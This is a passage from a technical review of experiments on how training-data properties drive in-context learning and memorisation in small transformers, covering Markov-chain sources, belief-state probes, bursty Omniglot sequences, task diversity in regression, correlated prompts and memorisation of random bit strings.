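To test whether the plateau helps or delays learning, they trained networks on chains whose overall symbol frequencies carried no useful information. These networks learned to use pairs much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain, which suggests that learning to use single-symbol frequencies delays learning to use pairs. On chains in which each symbol depends on the previous two, a network with three heads per layer went through one more stage, moving from single symbols to pairs to triples.

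*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this design assumes unlimited data and does not establish how robust the network is to a change in the prior, the distribution from which the chains are drawn. The assumption of unlimited data limits what the experiment can show about memorisation, because the network has nothing to memorise if no chain recurs.

### Memorised chains and chains read from the context

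In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) made memorisation possible by drawing K chains before training and using only those. K sets the diversity of the data, much as the number of tasks does in regression experiments. Each chain has ten states, all visible as symbols, and strings are up to 256 symbols long. The network is a two-layer transformer with MLPs.

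They compared the network with ten-state versions of the four predictors in the table, averaging the divergence over strings from the training chains and from new ones. The new chains are needed because a memorising network will fail on them but a pair-counting network won't. On the training chains, memorisation needs fewer symbols. When there are 128 of these chains, the predictor that identifies the chain from pairs is near its best after about 100 symbols, whereas pair counting needs about 10,000 to become comparable.

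Earlier work by Park and colleagues had described the resulting phases, and Gibson and colleagues reproduced them. Nearly every network started by predicting from overall frequencies. What came next depended on K:

- **Below about 94 chains,** the network learned to recognise the training chains, first from overall frequencies and then gradually from pairs. It did not generalise to new chains.
- **Above about 94,** it switched abruptly to counting pairs, which works on any chain.
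- **Somewhat above that threshold,** it later gave up pair counting and memorised the chains after all.

They also estimate that beyond about 7,000 chains the network would never go back to memorising. They got this number by fitting a curve to the delay before memorisation sets in, which grows rapidly with K. Their main runs stopped at 1,024 chains, and extrapolating the fraction of chains that the network memorises gives a limit of about 5,000 instead. The evidence that a limit exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its exact value.

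The two ways of using pairs have different mechanisms. Pair counting uses a statistical induction head. For memorisation, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols, the second attention layer averages these codes over the whole string, and the last MLP combines the average with the current symbol to produce the prediction. Gibson and colleagues call this circuit a task recognition head and the average a task vector. To test it, they inserted the task vector from a string generated by one chain while the network processed a string from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's transition probabilities, which is strong evidence that it uses the vector.

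They explain the lower threshold by which of the two circuits the network learns first. Slowing the learning of the pair-counting circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the last MLP the identity of the chain raised it about tenfold. In both cases, a network needed more diverse data to learn pair counting before it memorised the chains. Near the threshold, the outcome depends on chance, so a single run can look conclusive and still be misleading. At K = 94, with the same chains and 64 different random starts, some networks developed pair counting early and others had not done so after 50,000 training steps.

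The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. A simplified model of the task recognition head could usefully memorise more chains when the task vector was larger, and removing one hidden layer from the final MLP cut the number of chains by a factor of ten.

Knowing the generator also helped explain how the induction head starts to form. In a random ten-state chain, the probability of returning to the same state after two steps averages about 10.8%, slightly more than the 10% expected by chance. A network that is still averaging over the whole string can therefore predict slightly better by putting extra weight on the previous symbol, which is the first half of an induction head. Gibson and colleagues trained a simplified transformer on strings whose second-to-last symbol had been resampled to remove this correlation. Attention to the previous symbol then grew with the square of training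 time instead of in proportion to it, as they had predicted from theory.

### Belief states inside the network

The comparisons so far use Markov chains, whose states are visible. When the states are hidden, a good predictor must track a belief about the current state, and the experimenter can calculate the correct belief after every prefix. The obvious place to look for this belief in the model is the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output.

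In 2024 Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. The possible beliefs about the hidden state form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the three belief probabilities from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream. The regression reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs between inputs, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone couldn't have produced the shape.

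This result is less surprising than it looks in the picture, because in Mess3 the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief. Any network that predicts the next symbol well must therefore carry the same information, whether or not it tracks hidden states in any richer sense.

The random-random-XOR source is a better test, because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-symbol probabilities. The readout failed on each layer alone but succeeded on the activations of all layers together. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched those between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not those between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). So the network keeps distinctions that it doesn't need for predicting the next symbol. However, combining layers also gives the regression many more inputs, which makes a good fit easier to get.

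A successful linear readout shows that a weighted sum can extract the information, but not that the network uses it. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network carries out Bayesian updates with these representations. Such a test would involve altering the belief inside the network and checking that its predictions change as Bayes' rule requires, as Gibson and colleagues did with the task vector. Good prediction also doesn't guarantee a successful readout, since one hand-built transformer solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

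A readout can also fail to distinguish two ways of storing the same belief. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small sources in parallel and combined their outputs into a single token, giving 432 possible tokens. Nothing in the data marked a token as having parts. Each source has three states, so a belief about its state varies in two dimensions. A network could store five separate beliefs in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, or one joint belief about all the combinations of states in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. When the sources are independent, both ways give the best possible predictions.

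Linear regression recovered all five beliefs, but it could have done so whether the network represented them separately or as one joint belief. The number of dimensions shows that the network represented them separately. At the start of training, it needed about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in its activations, and by the end it needed 11. The main network's width of 120 was too small to hold the full joint belief, but networks of width 480 gave similar results.

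They then replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones, so that separate beliefs about the five sources were no longer enough. An observer can't tell whether a given token is genuine, and this uncertainty links the beliefs. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps, and used more dimensions later if there was enough noise. The 2026 study presents this as evidence that transformers have a built-in preference for splitting the world into parts. It might also be another case of a network learning the simplest useful statistics first, as in the experiments on Markov chains.

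### A language-like source with known probabilities

These sources have at most a few hundred symbols and no grammar. In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema built one that is much closer to natural language. They derived a probabilistic context-free grammar from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books. The grammar has 2.5 million weighted rules for expanding a sentence into phrases and phrases into words, and a vocabulary of 54,497 words. They generated 7.5 million sentences from it and trained small language models on them.

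Perplexity here is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. For prediction from left to right, the lowest possible perplexity was 183.1, and a small GPT-2-style model reached 192.8, a gap of about 0.07 bits per word. For models that fill in a missing word using the text on both sides, the limit was 63.9, and the best model reached 71.1, a gap of 0.15 bits. The second kind of model has lower perplexity because its task is easier, but comparison with the limits shows that it falls further short of what is possible. The exact algorithm was so slow that the left-to-right limit rests on only 1,100 word probabilities, which makes the 0.07-bit gap approximate.

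The grammar loses part of what makes real text predictable. A model of the same kind trained on the original sentences reached a perplexity of 115.0, even though it had far fewer sentences to learn from. The rules capture syntax but only some of the relationships between particular words, so they produce sentences such as "It met Calvin's lips and closed the wind." A network that comes close to the best possible perplexity on the generated corpus has learned the grammar's probabilities, which differ from those of English.

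### Where exact computation fails

Filtering takes little computation when the source has few hidden states. With m states, each update takes at most m² multiplications, but m can grow very fast when sources are combined. Twenty independent three-state sources have about 3.5 billion joint states. If their outputs interact so that the experimenter can't treat them separately, exact filtering is impractical.

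When the parameters are unknown, the exact best prediction can be hard to compute. For a visible Markov chain, the experimenter can account for every possible set of transition probabilities by counting pairs of adjacent symbols. If the states are hidden, the experimenter can't see which transitions occurred, so the exact answer requires a sum over all possible paths through the states, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the string. Even some simple predictors have no exact formula. Edelman and colleagues could only approximate the best predictor based on overall frequencies, and Gibson and colleagues replaced it with a convenient approximation. When a baseline is approximate, a small divergence between it and the model may be due to error in the baseline.

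An exact baseline can still be unfair if it uses information that the network lacks. On ten-symbol strings from the source that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, a predictor that is given the starting phase has an average loss of 0.333 bits per symbol. The best predictor that has to infer the phase averages 0.492. A network that averages 0.492 is therefore predicting as well as it can, but it would appear to fall short if compared with the first predictor.

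*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave each baseline the same information as the network it was compared with. Each prompt contained 30 numerical examples that followed one linear rule up to a change point and another afterwards. Networks that received the exact change point closely matched an oracle that also received it. A network that received only the interval in which the change would fall closely tracked a different baseline, which weights all the possible change points by their probability. Before the change, this network made larger errors than the fully informed one because its predictions, like the baseline's, had to account for several possible change points.

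Another network received no information about the change point. But every change point in training fell between the 10th and 20th examples, so the network could learn this interval from the training data. The fair baseline for this network is therefore the one that uses the interval.

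## Changing one data property at a time to explain in-context learning

Saying that a property of the training data causes in-context learning can mean that networks learn in context whenever the data have it (it is sufficient), that they never do so without it (it is necessary), or that changing it affects how well, how soon or how often they do so (it contributes). A property can contribute even if some networks learn in context without it and others fail to with it. If adding the property makes in-context learning appear, that is evidence that it is sufficient, but another property might have the same effect. If removing it makes in-context learning disappear, that is evidence that it is necessary, but it may do nothing on its own.

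To measure how much a data property contributes to a behaviour, an experimenter trains networks at several values of a control parameter and plots the behaviour against it, as in a pharmacologist's dose-response curve. Two values are rarely enough, because the behaviour may appear suddenly at a threshold or be strongest at an intermediate value. Other properties may change with the parameter, as the entropy rate did with the switching probability of a two-state chain. For example, if a generator draws from more kinds of object, each kind appears less often, and the experimenter needs a matched control to separate the two effects.

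All such results depend on the rest of the experiment. The same data may affect a transformer but not another architecture, and an effect may reverse with longer training. The random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data, can decide the outcome near a threshold, as it did in the Markov-chain experiments of Gibson and colleagues. This is easy to miss with only a few runs. If one run in five fails on average, a set of five runs will contain no failures about a third of the time.

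### Image sequences that allow two solutions

In 2022 Chan and colleagues used this approach to test features of natural language that they suspected of producing in-context learning. Instead of text, they used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence consisted of eight drawings, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth drawing, the query, whose label the network had to predict.

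Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could predict the query's label in two ways. It could memorise the label of every character, which is in-weights learning, or find an earlier drawing of the query's character in the sequence and copy the label next to it, which is in-context learning.

Copying works only if the query's character appears earlier in the sequence. In the "bursty" sequences, it appeared in three of the eight drawings. A second character also appeared three times, so that the network couldn't succeed by repeating the most common label. In the other sequences, the characters were chosen at random from 1,600, so the query's character appeared among the eight only about 0.5% of the time. The experiment varied the proportion of bursty sequences.

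Training accuracy cannot show which method a network uses, because both give the same answer. Chan and colleagues therefore scored them on separate test sequences:

- **In-context learning.** The prompt held four drawings of each of two characters that the network had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. The experimenters compared only the network's scores for 0 and 1, so guessing gives 50%.
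- **In-weights learning.** The characters and labels were those of training, but no character appeared twice, so there was nothing to copy. Guessing gives 1 in 1,600.

Chan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with about 830,000 parameters for 500,000 steps, with three or five runs per setting. As the proportion of bursty sequences rose, in-context learning improved and in-weights learning got worse. They then fixed the proportion at 90% and varied other properties. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects. In-context learning also improved when a character could have several labels, with one chosen at random for each sequence and kept throughout it.

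The last manipulation changed how much the drawings of each character differed. Each character was represented by a single fixed image at one extreme, by noisy copies of one image in between, and by all 20 people's drawings at the other extreme. More variation tended to produce more in-context learning, which surprised the experimenters because variation makes the task harder. Their explanation is that variation hampers memorising more than it hampers copying.

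### What the manipulations changed

Chan and colleagues conclude that in-context learning needs both burstiness and many classes (here, characters). Neither is sufficient alone in their setting. Multiple labels and varied drawings also contribute.

Raising the proportion of bursty sequences changes two things at once. It makes characters cluster, and it makes the context useful for predicting the label. A control could keep the clusters but put unrelated labels next to the repeated drawings. Copying a label from the context would then give wrong answers, and it is hard to see why a network would learn to do it. In-context learning therefore probably depends on the information in the clusters, and repetition alone is unlikely to be sufficient.

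Changing the number of characters causes a similar problem. With 1,600 characters instead of 100, each one appears a sixteenth as often, so the network has less practice at memorising it. Chan and colleagues compared networks after equal numbers of exposures to each character. The network with 1,600 characters was still much slower to memorise them, so rarity isn't the whole explanation. When they rotated and mirrored the originals to make 12,800 characters, in-context learning improved again. But some characters are symmetrical, so the same shape could now have several labels, which they acknowledge may explain part of the improvement.

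### Common and rare characters

In all these experiments every character was equally common, and networks that learned in context did little memorising. Large language models do both. Chan and colleagues suspected that the skewed frequencies of words were responsible, and drew the characters from a Zipfian distribution, in which the character of rank x has probability

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}.$$

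With 12,800 characters, the ten most common make up 0.08% of the draws at α = 0, about 29% at α = 1 and about 94% at α = 2. As α rose, in-context learning declined and memorisation of the ten most common characters improved. At α = 1, the same network did both well. Networks did not memorise rare characters at any value of α.

Testing only α = 0 and α = 2 would have suggested a simple trade-off and missed that the two abilities coexist when α is about 1. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow an exponent of about 1. Chan and colleagues call this match a coincidence and warn that the best value may differ under other training conditions.

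The result also depends on how answers are scored. Networks trained at α = 1 did relatively worse when they could answer with any label, rather than only 0 or 1, because they less often gave a label from the prompt. They could copy the right label when restricted to those two, but did not reliably do so otherwise.

### The same data with recurrent networks

To test whether the data were sufficient regardless of architecture, Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with a basic recurrent network and with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores. Recurrent networks read a sequence one element at a time and carry forward a fixed-size memory, whereas attention can access any earlier element. For each architecture and depth (2 or 12 layers), the researchers tried 15 combinations of learning rate and warm-up time, for a total of 90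 runs.

None of the 60 recurrent runs learned in context better than chance. The transformers were also as good or slightly better at memorising, so the recurrent networks had not simply specialised in that. The architectures were only roughly matched in size, with about 628,000 parameters in the 12-layer LSTM and 831,000 in the transformer. This difference seems unlikely to explain a complete failure, particularly as the two-layer networks were closer in size.

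The experiment shows that this kind of data isn't sufficient for in-context learning in these recurrent networks. Recurrent networks can learn in context, however, and earlier researchers had trained them to do so by assigning new labels in every sequence, which makes memorising the labels useless. Here the labels were fixed, so a network could reduce its training loss by memorising them, without using the earlier examples in the sequence.

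### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues had noticed that some networks began to lose their in-context learning during training, mainly when fewer of the sequences were bursty. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) took a setting that had strongly favoured in-context learning, with 1,600 characters and only bursty sequences, and trained for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000. In-context learning peaked after the point where the 2022 runs had stopped, then slowly disappeared while the training loss kept falling.

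In-context learning declined after reaching a peak, which is odd because copying was enough to solve every training sequence. Because of this decline, a dose-response curve measured at one point in training may not hold at another. More varied drawings of each character gave a higher peak but a steeper decline. Skewed frequencies with α = 1 greatly delayed the peak and made the decline gentler, so an early measurement can make skew look harmful even though it helps in-context learning last. At α = 2, in-context learning never appeared.

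Singh and colleagues also controlled for dataset size. They trained one network on 12,800 characters with 20 images each and another on 1,600 characters with 160 images each, giving both 256,000 image-label pairs. In-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly in the network with more characters. The total number of pairs can't explain this difference, but each character appeared only an eighth as often in that run, which they suggest may be the reason.

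They suspected that in-context learning and memorising compete for space inside the network. Wider networks kept in-context learning for longer. But width might make in-context learning easier, so they trained other networks on data that only one of the two methods could solve. Greater width consistently helped memorising but not in-context learning, which fits the idea that the two methods compete less in wider networks. Penalising large weights kept in-context learning from declining for as long as the networks were trained, although those networks then memorised little or nothing.

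Singh and colleagues ran every experiment with only two seeds. They also saw the decline when they replaced the images with clusters of token vectors from the LLaMA language models, but the sequences still consisted of items and labels. They did not test whether a language model loses in-context learning when it is trained on text for too long.

### What replaces it

A later experiment changed the description of what happens after the peak. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the decline in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Each sequence now had two labelled drawings and a query. With four kinds of test prompt, they could distinguish methods that the earlier scoring had run together:

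| Test prompt | Method that gives the right answer |
|---|---|
| The two labels are replaced with 0 and 1 | Copying the label of the matching drawing |
| Neither the query's character nor its label appears | Pure memory |
| The correct label appears, but next to a different character | Memory, or memory used to choose among the labels in the prompt |
| The two characters have swapped labels | Either, with the answer showing which method dominates |

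The network barely rose above chance on the second test but reached 98.7% on the third by the end of training. It had learned which label belonged to each character, but could use that knowledge only if the label was in the prompt. The 2023 account described the replacement as in-weights learning. In this smaller network it was a hybrid, which a test that never showed the correct label would not have detected.

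The two methods also share parts. During the in-context phase, first-layer heads attend to the previous position and second-layer heads use this to find the match, as in an ordinary induction head. Later the first-layer heads attend to their own position instead, while the second layer hardly changes. To check this, the experimenters put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the network, and found that versions from after the initial phase of training behaved almost the same as before. They argue that the slow growth of the hybrid method helps in-context learning to appear because it builds the shared second layer.

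They then made one change to the data. The query and its matching drawing had usually been by different people, and now they were the same image. In-context learning persisted, so the inexact match had contributed to its loss, at least in this network. The 2022 and 2023 experiments had found that variation between drawings encourages in-context learning early on, so the same property can promote a behaviour at first and help to eliminate it later.

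### How many tasks a network needs to see

In image sequences it is hard to say what the ideal prediction would be, because nobody knows the exact probabilities of handwritten shapes. Linear regression avoids this problem. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, gave a transformer up to 16 examples, each made of eight random numbers **x** and a target

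$$y = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + \text{noise},$$

with noise variance σ² = 0.25. The eight weights in **w** were the same throughout a prompt, and the network had to infer them from the examples. Each choice of **w** is a task. Raventós and colleagues drew M tasks before training and used only those, so M was the control parameter.

Two ideal predictors bracket the network's behaviour. One knows the M training tasks and averages them according to how well each fits the examples so far:

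$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,\mathbf{w}_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - \mathbf{w}_i^{\top}\mathbf{x}_j)^2\right).$$

The other is ridge regression, which is the best predictor when **w** could be any vector drawn from a normal distribution:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}\mathbf{y},$$

where the rows of X are the inputs so far and **y** contains their targets. Memorising gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, while ridge regression also works on new ones.

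With up to about 64 tasks, the network matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks M increased, the network moved towards ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. The change was gradual, and a single curve was not enough to tell whether the network was approaching ridge regression or had just not finished memorising.

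Raventós and colleagues separated these possibilities by changing the amount of data without changing the number of tasks. In the basic run the network saw 128 million sequences, or about 3,900 per task when there were 32,768 tasks. They then doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences per step. More data moved the network towards memorising when there were between about 1,000 and 16,000 tasks, and towards ridge regression when there were 32,768 or more. When they doubled the number of steps instead, the direction of the effect again changed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks.

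Below the threshold, more sequences from the same tasks make the network worse at new tasks, whereas extra data helps above it. This reversal is stronger evidence than the original curve. The experiment also separates two properties that usually grow together when people collect a bigger dataset.

The threshold depends on the model, the training and the data. For a smaller transformer, it lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. For the larger one, it rose roughly in proportion to the number of input dimensions, from about 2¹⁴ tasks with eight dimensions to about 2¹⁶ with 32, with the signal-to-noise ratio held constant. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Making the small network deeper or wider raised it, which makes sense if extra capacity helps with memorising.

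"Diversity" can also mean how much of the space of tasks the training set covers. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied this coverage using tasks that were directions on a sphere, training only on those within a chosen angle of one pole. Once this angle exceeded about 120 degrees, networks learned a solution that worked over the whole sphere. The threshold stayed about the same as the number of dimensions changed. A generator that drew a million tasks from a small region would therefore be diverse in number of tasks but not in coverage.

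### One explanation for thresholds and fading

The regression experiments and the image experiments may show different aspects of the same process. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared networks with a memorising predictor and a generalising predictor in three settings: regression, classification, and guessing the contents of an urn from the balls drawn so far. In all three, increasing the number of tasks while keeping the length of training constant moved the network from memorising to generalising. Training for longer on a fixed, intermediate number of tasks moved it back to memorising.

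Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's output as a weighted average of two predictors, one that memorises the training tasks and one that generalises. Each predictor's weight depends on how well it fits the training data and how complex it is. Early in training the generalising predictor dominates because it is simpler. As training goes on, the memorising predictor's lower loss counts for more and eventually outweighs its complexity. With more tasks there is more to memorise and less to gain from it, so the change comes later. After fitting the model's three free constants on some runs, they could predict the behaviour of others. They also predicted, and found, that the time until a network starts memorising grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

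A threshold might therefore just mark where the experimenter stopped training. Raventós and colleagues tested this by training their small network for 2 million steps, four times as long as before, and the threshold didn't move. Gibson and colleagues also estimate that a permanent limit exists for their Markov chains. They trained three networks for a million steps on an endless supply of new chains, then tested them on 10,000 arbitrary chains to see what a network with nothing to memorise could score on their measure of memorisation. The evidence favours a real limit in these settings, but no finite run can prove that a network would never start memorising.

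Fading also requires tasks to recur, since otherwise there is nothing to memorise. The standard training data in *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a study of in-context classification, contained about 410 million different sets of class vectors, far too many for fading to occur.

### Correlated examples and the effective length of a prompt

In the regression experiments so far, the examples in a prompt were independent of each other, but neighbouring items in real sequences tend to be similar. In *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt with correlated examples acts like a shorter prompt with independent ones, and derived a formula for the shorter prompt's length.

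A prompt has ℓ examples. Each input **x** has d random components, and its label is **w**ᵀ**x** plus independent noise of variance ρ, on a scale where the label without noise has variance 1. The correlation between the inputs at positions a and b is K_ab. The formula needs only one number from this whole table of correlations:

$$k_2 = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{a,b} K_{ab}^2.$$

k₂ is the sum of a position's squared correlations with every position, including itself, averaged over all positions. It is 1 for independent inputs, and any correlation between positions increases it.

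The derivation starts from linear attention, a simplified form of attention that is easier to analyse. The main information it extracts from the prompt is an estimate of **w**, obtained by multiplying each input by its label and averaging:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \frac{d}{\ell}\sum_a y_a\,\mathbf{x}_a.$$

On average this equals **w**. When ℓ and d are large, the variance of its error in each component is approximately

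$$\frac{d}{\ell}\,(k_2 + \rho).$$

For independent examples the variance is (d/ℓ)(1 + ρ). A correlated prompt is therefore as informative as an independent one of length ℓ_eff if

$$\frac{1+\rho}{\ell_{\text{eff}}} = \frac{k_2+\rho}{\ell}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell.$$

Letey and colleagues prove that the same substitution gives the error of the whole trained model, including the effect of having finite training data.

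Take a prompt of 100 examples with noise variance 0.25, where the correlation at distance t is e^(−t/5). Neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.82. The squared correlations around a position in the middle add up to about 5.07, and positions near the ends have fewer neighbours, which brings the average down to k₂ ≈ 4.94. The effective length is then

$$\frac{1 + 0.25}{4.94 + 0.25}\times 100 \approx 24.$$

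So three-quarters of the examples are, in effect, wasted. Fewer are wasted when the labels are noisier, because each label has its own noise and even near-identical inputs help to average it out. With a noise variance of 4, the same prompt would be worth about 56 independent examples.

One of the formula's two main conditions is that the correlations are weak, meaning that k₂ stays bounded as the prompt and the number of dimensions grow together. If correlations extend over a fixed fraction of the prompt, independent information no longer grows in proportion to the number of examples, and the error can vary from one training set to another instead of settling at a predictable value. In the extreme case, all the inputs are identical and k₂ = ℓ. The formula would give 100 such examples an effective length of about 1.25, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

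The query must also be independent of the examples. Letey and colleagues tested the formula with 32-dimensional inputs, 128 examples per prompt and five seeds. It was a good approximation for three attention architectures, although they had derived it only for the simplified linear one. They reported the best checkpoint of each run, so the results don't show whether longer training would change the effect.

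### When the query resembles the examples

Correlation has the opposite effect when it extends to the query, because the examples then provide information about the query's label itself as well as evidence about **w**. In the worked case, suppose the query follows the last example and has a correlation of 0.82 with it. Their labels then have a correlation of about 0.65 after allowing for noise. Without any information about **w**, a predictor could multiply the last label by 0.65 and account for about 43% of the variance in the query's label.

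To isolate this effect, Letey and colleagues kept the correlations within the prompt fixed and compared an independent query with a correlated one. The correlated query reduced the error in every architecture, modestly for linear attention and much more for softmax attention, the standard kind in transformers.

Softmax attention probably has the advantage over linear attention because of how it weights the examples. It applies an exponential function to each example's match with the query, so the closest matches can receive most of the weight. In linear attention, an example's weight grows only in proportion to its match, and the prompt affects the prediction only through a few sums. Letey and colleagues offer this as an interpretation. Their theory describes linear attention and doesn't explain the size of the softmax advantage.

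Generating whole sequences, including the query, with longer correlations would change two things at once. The prompt would contain less independent evidence about **w** but more information about the query, and the balance between these effects would depend on the kind of attention. A network with softmax attention might then appear to cope well with redundant examples when it was actually using the query's similarity to the most recent ones.

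## Removing all structure to explain memorisation

Most of the experiments on in-context learning raised or lowered one property of the data. Elimination is a blunter design: the experimenter deletes a suspected cause altogether, retrains the model and checks whether the behaviour persists. If it does, the deleted property wasn't necessary. If it disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because a deletion usually removes several properties at once.

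Making every symbol in a sequence a fair coin flip removes all structure, so the next symbol can be predicted only by having seen the same string before. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) uses such strings to study why larger language models memorise text after fewer repetitions.

### The finding in language models

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on repeated passes over WikiText-103, a corpus of about 103 million tokens. They counted a token as memorised if the model, given the true text before it, ranked it as the most likely next token. Larger models needed fewer passes to get 90% of the tokens right. This was still true when the learning rate was kept fixed, and the paper does not establish the cause.

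Their measure also counts good guesses, since a model trained on English can predict many tokens correctly in text it has never seen. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) controlled for guessing by comparing GPT-Neo models with GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. They gave both the openings of passages from GPT-Neo's training data and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. A tenfold increase in size raised the GPT-Neo models' success rate by 19 percentage points, but the GPT-2 models showed no such growth. One GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

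Larger models memorise more, but this may be because they predict language better and so have less left to store. A model that already gives the right word a probability of 1/4 has two bits left to store, while one that gives it 1/1,000 has about ten. Larger models might also store more each time they see a text, regardless of its meaning. Random bits rule out the first explanation because a model of any size has one bit to store per symbol.

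### A hundred thousand strings of coin flips

Nguyen and colleagues trained networks only on a fixed set of 100,000 random strings of 100 bits. They ranked the strings and sampled the string at rank k with probability proportional to 1/k, so the most common string made up about 8% of the training examples and the rarest about one in 1.2 million. The networks had 12 layers and trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 256 strings, so the most common string would come up about 4.2 million times per run and the rarest about 42 times.

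They also trained networks with a single attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP, for 80,000 steps. In both designs they varied the number and width of the attention heads, but the final loss depended almost entirely on the total number of parameters. They counted a string as memorised once the network predicted 90% of its bits correctly, given the true bits before each one.

The number of memorised strings grew in proportion to the number of parameters. Models with one layer memorised about 5 strings per thousand parameters, and models with twelve layers memorised about 10. At 100 bits per string, these rates correspond to capacities of about 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter.

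Counting 100 bits for each string is too generous, however. If a network is right 90% of the time at every position, it need hold only

$$1 - h(0.1) = 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

per position, or 53 bits per string, which would roughly halve both estimates. The errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. It takes about 17 bits to tell 100,000 random strings apart, and until then even a network with a perfect memory has to guess which string it is reading. For the rarest strings its accuracy would be only a little above 90%. A network that guesses the first 20 bits and is certain of the other 80 also scores 90%, but it holds 80 bits. There is an error in the other direction too, because strings just below the threshold count for nothing even if the network has stored much of them.

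Measuring memorisation by total loss avoids the need for a threshold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on sequences of random tokens and measured how many bits the models saved when used to encode the training data. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The scoring may explain the higher figure, but so may the amount of training, since their networks processed about two billion sequences, 40 times as many as the 12-layer networks of Nguyen and colleagues.

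Measured capacity depends heavily on how often each fact is repeated. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier measurements of 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for its own small transformers, measured with random labels. The proportional growth of capacity with model size is therefore much better established than any particular number of bits per parameter.

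### Learning to memorise

Larger networks also memorised a string of any given rank earlier in training, and therefore after fewer presentations, since every network received strings at the same rate. Within a single network, rarer strings needed fewer presentations than common ones. Rare strings appear less often, so the network usually memorises them later. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that memorising some strings makes a network better at memorising others, and called this meta-memorisation.

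In that comparison, though, rarity and time change together. To separate them, after 40,000 steps the experimenters replaced every string with a new random one, keeping the same distribution of frequencies. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training. Strings of the same frequency needed fewer presentations after the switch than before.

The largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after a single presentation. These were the strings it memorised fastest in their range of ranks, so they show its best performance rather than its typical performance.

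Others had seen similar effects. In *Leveraging Random Label Memorization for Unsupervised Pre-Training* (2018), a network that had memorised random labels learned a reshuffled set much faster. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024), Speicher, Khan and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model, on one random string of 1,024 letters at a time. The model needed 29 passes to learn its first string, but only 8 after memorising 15 others.

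The switch shows that earlier training helps, but not which of its effects is responsible. The first 40,000 steps also change the size of the weights, and that alone could speed up later learning. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) still found faster learning in image networks after accounting for the scale of the weights. A useful control for the binary strings would be to first train a network for the same number of steps on random strings that never recur, so that it has nothing to memorise.

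### How fast the memorising improves

The number of presentations that strings of different ranks need can be turned into an estimate of how quickly the network improves. Suppose one presentation at step t stores an amount of the string proportional to t^β. A string of rank k comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k, so by step t the network has stored an amount proportional to t^(β+1)/k. The network has memorised the string when this reaches a fixed total, at step τ_k, which gives

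$$\tau_k^{\,\beta+1} \propto k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau_k \propto k^{1/(\beta+1)}.$$

The number of presentations up to that step is proportional to the frequency times the number of steps:

$$n_k \propto \frac{\tau_k}{k} \propto k^{-\beta/(\beta+1)}.$$

If the measured number of presentations falls as k^(−a), then

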